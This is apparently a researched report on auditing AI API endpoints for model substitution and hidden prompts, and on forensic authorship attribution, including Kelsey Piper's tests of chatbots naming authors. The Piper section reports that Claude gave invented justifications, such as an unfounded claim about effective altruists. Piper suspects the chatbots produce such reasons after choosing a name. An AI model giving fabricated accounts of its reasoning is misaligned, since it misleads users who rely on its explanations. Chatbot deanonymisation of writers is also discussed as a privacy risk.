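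*Real Money, Fake Models* found many more failures than Parikh. Both used identification rather than equality testing, so the difference probably has more to do with the type of seller. Parikh audited open-weight models, which hosts can download for free, on a marketplace that discloses its routing. A reseller of GPT-5 has to pay for every genuine answer, so it saves money by substituting a cheaper model. Customers also have little recourse, because individuals without a verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 unofficial resellers.

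Two smaller audits fit this explanation. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six platforms, and most of the seven sold premium proprietary models. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own service, and it accepted all nine as matches.

### Gemma 4 sold as Llama 4 Maverick

The endpoint's one-word answers pointed strongly to Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates. Gemma 4's lead averaged 7 nats per question, a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 from four answers, though these ratios aren't calibrated. Four days later, Parikh repeated the questions with and without his own system prompt, which on many services replaces the host's default prompt. Gemma 4 was the best match both times.

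An unusual setting or a model missing from the list might still have produced that match, so Parikh looked for evidence that didn't depend on the one-word answers. He asked the endpoint for its name and maker, although a model's stated name is weak evidence on its own. It answered Gemma 4 and Google DeepMind in two of three attempts, while Maverick endpoints at two other hosts answered Llama and Meta every time.

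The bills provided a third kind of evidence, because hosts charge by the token and the count depends on the model's tokenizer.

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 at its own hosts | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is today's date?" | 20 tokens | 20 | 15 |
| A request to quote any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| A question about its name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

The token totals matched Gemma 4's exactly. They exceeded Maverick's by 5, 3 and 3, whereas a fixed hidden prompt would have added the same number of tokens to every message.

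A single explanation, that the endpoint was serving Gemma 4, accounts for all three findings. If it had been running Maverick, each finding would need a separate explanation. Some setting would have had to shift its most common answers towards Gemma's, something else would have had to make it give its name as Gemma, and a billing error would have had to reproduce Gemma's token counts three times.

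Parikh notified the host and OpenRouter on 14 October. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit version of Maverick, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

The substitution probably affected ordinary customers too. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a host, and four returned Gemma 4's token counts.

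### The other three mismatches

An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 most closely matched the older Kimi K2, with K2.5 second. Unlike other hosts' endpoints, it answered without reasoning first. When Parikh turned reasoning off at other hosts, K2.5 also looked like K2 at the three that gave usable answers, so the endpoint was probably running K2.5 with reasoning off. But the one-word answers aren't enough to rule out the older model.

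The second mismatch was on Mistral's own service, where the Mistral Small 3.2 endpoint matched a newer release, Mistral Small 2603, in two runs and an older model, Mixtral 8x22B, in another. Token counts couldn't distinguish the two Mistral Small releases because they share a tokenizer, but they did show 12 extra tokens on every message. Mistral may have been serving the newer release under the old name, or the extra tokens may belong to a hidden prompt that changed the answers.

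On the third endpoint, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the advertised model trailed the best match by only 0.25 nats per question, and the best match changed from Qwen 3.8 27B to Grok 4.5 in later runs. The endpoint's replies named DeepSeek, and its token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed 79 tokens. Two hosts with matching endpoints had the same surplus. However, the endpoint reasoned at far greater length than another host with that surplus, and its reasoning included the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google", though models can invent such instructions. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests that the endpoint was not running DeepSeek's weights, but leaves the case unresolved.

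Parikh had built the reference profiles without choosing which hosts supplied the answers, so the profiles for all four mismatches could have included answers from the endpoints under suspicion. He rebuilt them using only other hosts whose endpoints had matched. All four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matching endpoints he could recheck still matched.

### Palmyra X5 and Qwen

The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base model for it. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra's answers and those of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B, almost the same as the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers (0.140). This agrees with Parikh's finding that the two models are each other's nearest match. On Parikh's questions, Qwen3 235B matched Palmyra better than the next candidate did, by 2.3 nats per question.

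That doesn't prove Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen, since training on similar text can also make models answer alike. Both studies reached Palmyra through OpenRouter, where a one-line question counts as 243 input tokens. If most of those tokens are hidden text, that text could have influenced the answers in both studies.

Writer's technical report on X5's successor, Palmyra x6, names another company's model, GLM-5.2, as the base. That makes a similar origin for X5 more plausible, but doesn't show that the source was Qwen. Even if X5 derives from Qwen, using an open-weight model as a base isn't in itself fraud. Comparing X5's weights with Qwen's could help settle the question of origin, but Writer would have to cooperate.

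### Hidden prompts on the bill

Parikh looked for hidden prompts by sending "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter and checking the billed tokens. The question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, a gap too large for different tokenizers to plausibly explain. From the second request on, 1,152 of Grok's tokens came from a cache of previously processed text, so the added text was the same every time. Parikh couldn't read the added text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

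Hidden text is common and usually doesn't mean that a host has swapped the model. Parikh found 19 endpoints with higher token counts than other hosts of the same model, but 15 of them matched the advertised model. Wang and colleagues found that token counts at 44% of 75 endpoints differed from those expected from each model's official message format. But some counts were too low or changed between requests. Only nine endpoints had a constant surplus, which was a single token for five of them.

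A normal bill doesn't rule out hidden text. GPT-5, three later GPT-5 models and Muse Spark 1.3 gave the correct date, which they could only have guessed unless they had been told it, but their bills showed only 11 or 12 tokens. Bills can also be wrong. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten commercial gateways and found charges that differed from the announced prices.

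### Intent, fraud rates and later changes

Even firm evidence of a substitution doesn't show why it happened. The host that served Gemma 4 may have been cheating, or it may have sent requests to the wrong server by mistake. *Real Money, Fake Models* uses "deceptive model claim" for any endpoint whose fingerprint matches a model other than the one it is sold as, and states that the term doesn't establish intent. Bruckner likewise presents his results as statistical deviations, not accusations of fraud, and lists updated weights, approved quantization and caching as innocent causes.

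None of the failure rates estimates how common fraud is. The 46% comes from three resellers, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity, and they don't extend it to the other 14. The share of bad endpoints also doesn't show how many customers are affected. The endpoint serving Gemma 4 was one of 96 in Parikh's audit, but it apparently handled four of his ten unpinned requests for Maverick.

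Auditors can also miss hosts that cheat only some of the time. In simulations, Fang and colleagues detected 95% of services that sent as few as 15% of requests, chosen at random, to a substitute model. But Miao and colleagues point out that if a reseller sends recognisable audit questions to the real model, the auditor's estimate may not reflect what ordinary customers get.

A passing result also goes out of date. Four of the 17 unofficial resellers had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper, and resellers can change suppliers without telling customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore recommends that researchers who use resellers repeat a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests, and publish the raw answers so that others can check them.

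## Court cases and individual identifications

Evidence from writing style has helped convict killers who sent messages while posing as their victims. In those cases, the police had usually narrowed the possible authors to two, the victim and the suspect. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that a chatbot could name her as the author of unpublished passages without being given a list of candidates, but that it attributed her friends' messages to other people in their circle.

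### Jenny Nicholl's text messages

Jenny Nicholl, a 19-year-old from North Yorkshire, disappeared on 30 June 2005. In July, someone sent messages from her phone suggesting that she had run away to Scotland. The police suspected David Hodgson, a married man who had been involved with her. They asked the linguist Malcolm Coulthard whether Nicholl or Hodgson was more likely to have written the messages.

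Grant's *Text messaging forensics* describes how Coulthard compared messages known to be Nicholl's with messages known to be Hodgson's and found nine small differences. For example, Nicholl wrote "im" and "my", while Hodgson wrote "i am" and "me". The disputed messages contained "i am sorry" and "eating me sweets". Coulthard testified that they were inconsistent with Nicholl's style and compatible with Hodgson's. When pressed, he acknowledged that other people could also have written them and that his analysis couldn't single out Hodgson.

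Grant later quantified the comparison using the messages that had become public, of which 11 were by Nicholl, seven were by Hodgson and four were disputed. For each pair of messages, he divided the number of features they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average was 0.23 for two messages by Nicholl and 0.11 for two by Hodgson, and every pair with one message from each scored zero. The disputed messages were significantly less similar to Nicholl's than hers were to one another, but the same comparison for Hodgson showed no significant difference.

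These figures add little to Coulthard's analysis, as Grant acknowledges. Coulthard had picked the features because they separated the two writers, which partly explains the zero. The significance tests also count each pair of Nicholl's 11 messages twice, for a total of 110 pairs. With so few messages by Hodgson, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of a match.

The jury also had DNA evidence that contradicted Hodgson's denial that he had taken Nicholl to his huts in the woods, and evidence that he had hired cars whose mileage fitted trips to the places where the messages were sent. It convicted him in February 2008. He appealed, arguing that the linguistic evidence was unsound, and lost. According to Aston University's *Forensic linguistics*, the Court of Appeal found Coulthard's evidence suitably cautious and within the limits of the research. Coulthard worked at Aston,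 which wrote this account to demonstrate the value of its research.

### Debbie Starbuck's semicolons

Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in April 2010 and left Britain within a month, the NZ Herald reports. He then emailed her family about a trip that she had never joined. (Zeng and Nini place the murder on a cruise, which appears to be a mistake.)

*Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Roemling and Grieve, 2024) describes a case in which linguists compared disputed emails with the writing of two people, Debbie and Jamie. Debbie used semicolons often, while Jamie rarely did. The disputed emails contained even more semicolons than Debbie's own, so a simple count would have suggested that she wrote them. But the semicolons had the grammatical role that Jamie usually gave them. The linguists concluded that he had noticed Debbie's frequent use of semicolons but not the grammatical role she gave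 them.

An explanation like this needs care, because an analyst who already suspects the husband could attribute infrequent semicolons to his own habit and frequent ones to imitation. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) describe how they tried to limit such bias. Grieve analysed the texts, while Grant controlled which ones Grieve received and wrote the report for the court. Grant now recommends a version of this procedure in which the analyst first sees only the known texts and must settle on a list of distinguishing features before reading the disputed ones.

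The police had evidence against Starbuck besides the semicolons. He had two of his wife's bank cards in his wallet, had spent almost £65,000 of her money and had written a confession on his laptop. He admitted the murder and received a 30-year sentence in May 2013, according to LCCSA's *Killer* (2013), a news item from a London solicitors' association. His plea confirmed the linguists' conclusion, but it also meant that no jury had to weigh the semicolon evidence.

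### How a short list strengthens the evidence

The likelihood ratio for a spelling depends on who else could have written the message. In another of Grant's cases, one candidate always wrote "just", while the other wrote "just" a third of the time and "jst" otherwise. If only these two people could have sent a message, "just" is three times as probable from the first as from the second. If a stranger could have sent it, "just" is almost useless as evidence, because most people spell it that way.

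Hodgson's use of "me" for "my" follows northern English pronunciation, so it separates him from Nicholl but not from many other people in North Yorkshire. The evidence against him was therefore only as strong as the other reasons for ruling out anyone besides him and Nicholl.

In *TXT 4N6*, Grant tried to go beyond two candidates. In January 2009, Christopher Birks killed his wife Amanda, sent texts from her phone to make her seem alive, and set fire to their house. Grant compared 165 of Amanda's earlier messages with 203 of Christopher's. Grant began with 154 features and dropped those that were rare or that both writers used at similar rates, which left 18. For example, "wiv" for "with" appeared in 15 of Christopher's messages and none of Amanda's.

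Grant then checked ten messages from each of 500 other people, and nobody used either spouse's complete set of features. This is limited evidence, because someone with all eight of Christopher's habits might not show them all in ten short messages. Grant didn't claim to know how rare the style was. He concluded that some of the disputed messages were more likely to be Christopher's than Amanda's, but deliberately did not say that Christopher had written them. Others contained none of the 18 features, so this method couldn't help with those. Christopher admitted the murder.

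The best-known literary case also began with a suspected author. In 2013, someone told a *Sunday Times* journalist on Twitter that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by the supposed newcomer Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked the computer scientist Patrick Juola to compare the book with a novel by Rowling and one each by P. D. James, Val McDermid and Ruth Rendell. He measured word lengths, common words, four-character sequences and pairs of adjacent words. No single test was decisive, but Rowling was the only candidate who fitted reasonably well on all four.

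The test compared the book with the work of four novelists, so one of them would have come closest even if someone else had written it. A random choice among the four would have been Rowling a quarter of the time. The stylometry was useful because a tip that traced back to a lawyer at her law firm had already made her a serious candidate. The newspaper then approached Rowling's representatives, and she confirmed that she had written the book as Galbraith.

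*Impostors tending towards the wild* (Clarke and Grant, 2024) distinguishes between using authorship analysis to narrow a search for suspects, to support a search warrant and to prove a case. Juola's comparison was good enough for the first purpose because it gave the journalists a reason to ask Rowling, and a wrong result would have done them little harm.

### Analyses that courts rejected

Grant's *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* describes a dispute over a will, PS v LP, in which an expert relied heavily on software. The judge criticised and disregarded the evidence, apparently in part because the expert couldn't explain how the program had reached its result. Coulthard's nine features were less sophisticated than the software, but a jury could see them in the messages.

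In 2014, a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay US$50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos. Russia challenged the award on several grounds, including an authorship analysis which concluded that the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had written more than half of the award's sections. Coulthard and Grant, who wrote reports criticising the analysis, argued that it wrongly assumed that each section had a single author.

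The Hague Court of Appeal agreed in 2020 that this assumption was a problem. It accepted that Valasek had done some drafting, but held that the legal question depended on whether the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text, which they had, so even a correct attribution would not have settled it.

### Kelsey Piper's unpublished drafts

Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, gave chatbots passages of her own writing and asked who wrote them. Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words about the Ukrainian television series *Servant of the People*. She then tried other kinds of writing.

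| Passage by Piper | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft about *Servant of the People* | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K. J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

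Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory and used its incognito mode. The first passage produced the same result on a friend's computer and through the interface that developers use, so the chatbot probably didn't identify her from her account. In the instructions she published for the film review, she also told Claude not to search the web.

When one reader repeated the test, Claude first named Scott Alexander and Matt Yglesias. He then realised that most of the guesses were writers he had listed in his account preferences. After he deleted the list, Claude kept naming Piper. Another reader suggested that Claude might have learned that Piper often plays this guessing game, in which case the request alone would make her a likely answer. Giving Claude many other writers' passages with the same instructions would show how often it names her by mistake.

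The passages also contained clues besides style. Piper points out that the first is clearly the start of a political column, which narrows the list of likely authors. She had written publicly about education, the subject of the progress report, and about competitive debating, the subject of the college essay. The film review and the novel are better evidence that Claude recognised her style, because she had published nothing of either kind. Even there, it could have recognised her opinions or interests instead. A stricter test would have other people review the same film and check whether Claude still picked out her review.

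Claude's explanations don't help separate style from topic. It justified one answer by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement Piper is associated with, famously love the film she had reviewed. Piper doubts that they do, and suspects that the chatbots invent such reasons after choosing a name. An expert who gave a court this kind of explanation would be in a worse position than the expert in PS v LP.

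### Replications and wrong names

Other people's results were mixed. One blogger reported that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all identified him from three short passages, but none did so from his four college application essays from 2003. Another user had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on subject matter than on style. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers replicated Piper's finding with part of his 2019 book. That is a much easier test, because Claude's training data may have included the book or extracts from it.

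Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little under their real names. When she gave it one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. It mistook a second friend for another of their friends. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their social circle. If so, these errors are especially dangerous, because a manager trying to unmask an anonymous critic might readily believe a wrong answer that named the critic's close colleague.

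Piper's test measures how often Claude names her as the author of five passages she wrote and selected. To verify that she wrote a disputed text, an examiner would also need to know how often Claude names her when someone else is the author. Even if that were rare, Claude naming her would be weak evidence that she wrote an anonymous post if any of thousands of essayists could have written it.

With only two suspects, the same answer could be very strong evidence if Claude rarely mistook the other suspect's writing for hers. The mistakes with Piper's friends suggest that an examiner can't assume this, because suspects in a real case often know each other.

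### Was Reflection 70B really Claude?

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. He said it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had learned to correct its own mistakes. Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores with the weights he released, but a version hosted on a private server did better.

Users then noticed that the hosted version sometimes gave its name as Claude. It also left the word "Claude" out of some answers, as if a filter had removed it, and appeared to split text into tokens the way Claude did rather than the way Llama did. The users accused the developers of passing off Anthropic's model as their own.

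The name alone was weak evidence, since a model trained on Claude's answers can pick up Claude's name. The tokens were stronger evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model's tokenizer unchanged. Similar evidence from token counts later helped show that an endpoint sold as Maverick was serving Gemma 4.

Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and hosted the model, denied ever serving another company's model. He later published the weights and evaluation code, and attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug. Others could then check the model's performance, but they would have needed records from the server or from Anthropic to determine what the server had been running in September.

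### Why failures stay hidden

People hear about authorship analysis mainly when it appears to work. Suppose 1,000 people tried Piper's test and Claude named 50 of them. Those 50 would have a striking story to post, but readers couldn't work out the 5% success rate from the posts because most of the other 950 people would have little reason to write one.

Failures in court can be just as hard to find. In a murder case against Margaret James, the prosecution introduced an analysis of text messages, then withdrew it after seeing critical reports by Coulthard and Grant. Grant mentions this only in a footnote. If an analyst reaches no conclusion, or the police drop the evidence before trial, researchers have no judgment to count. Grant wrote in 2022 that no one had comprehensively surveyed how practitioners use these analyses or which ones reach court.

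A case that appears successful may still not test the method. In 2004, the police asked Grant to show within 40 hours that a terrorism suspect, Dhiren Barot, had written a document of about 30 pages. They charged Barot on the linguistic evidence alone. A judge ruled the evidence admissible, but Barot pleaded guilty before the trial, so nobody challenged it before a jury. Grant now thinks he compromised the analysis before it began by the way he took on the case and briefed his team. He still believes it gave strong evidence that Barot wrote the document, but admits that this belief may itself be biased.
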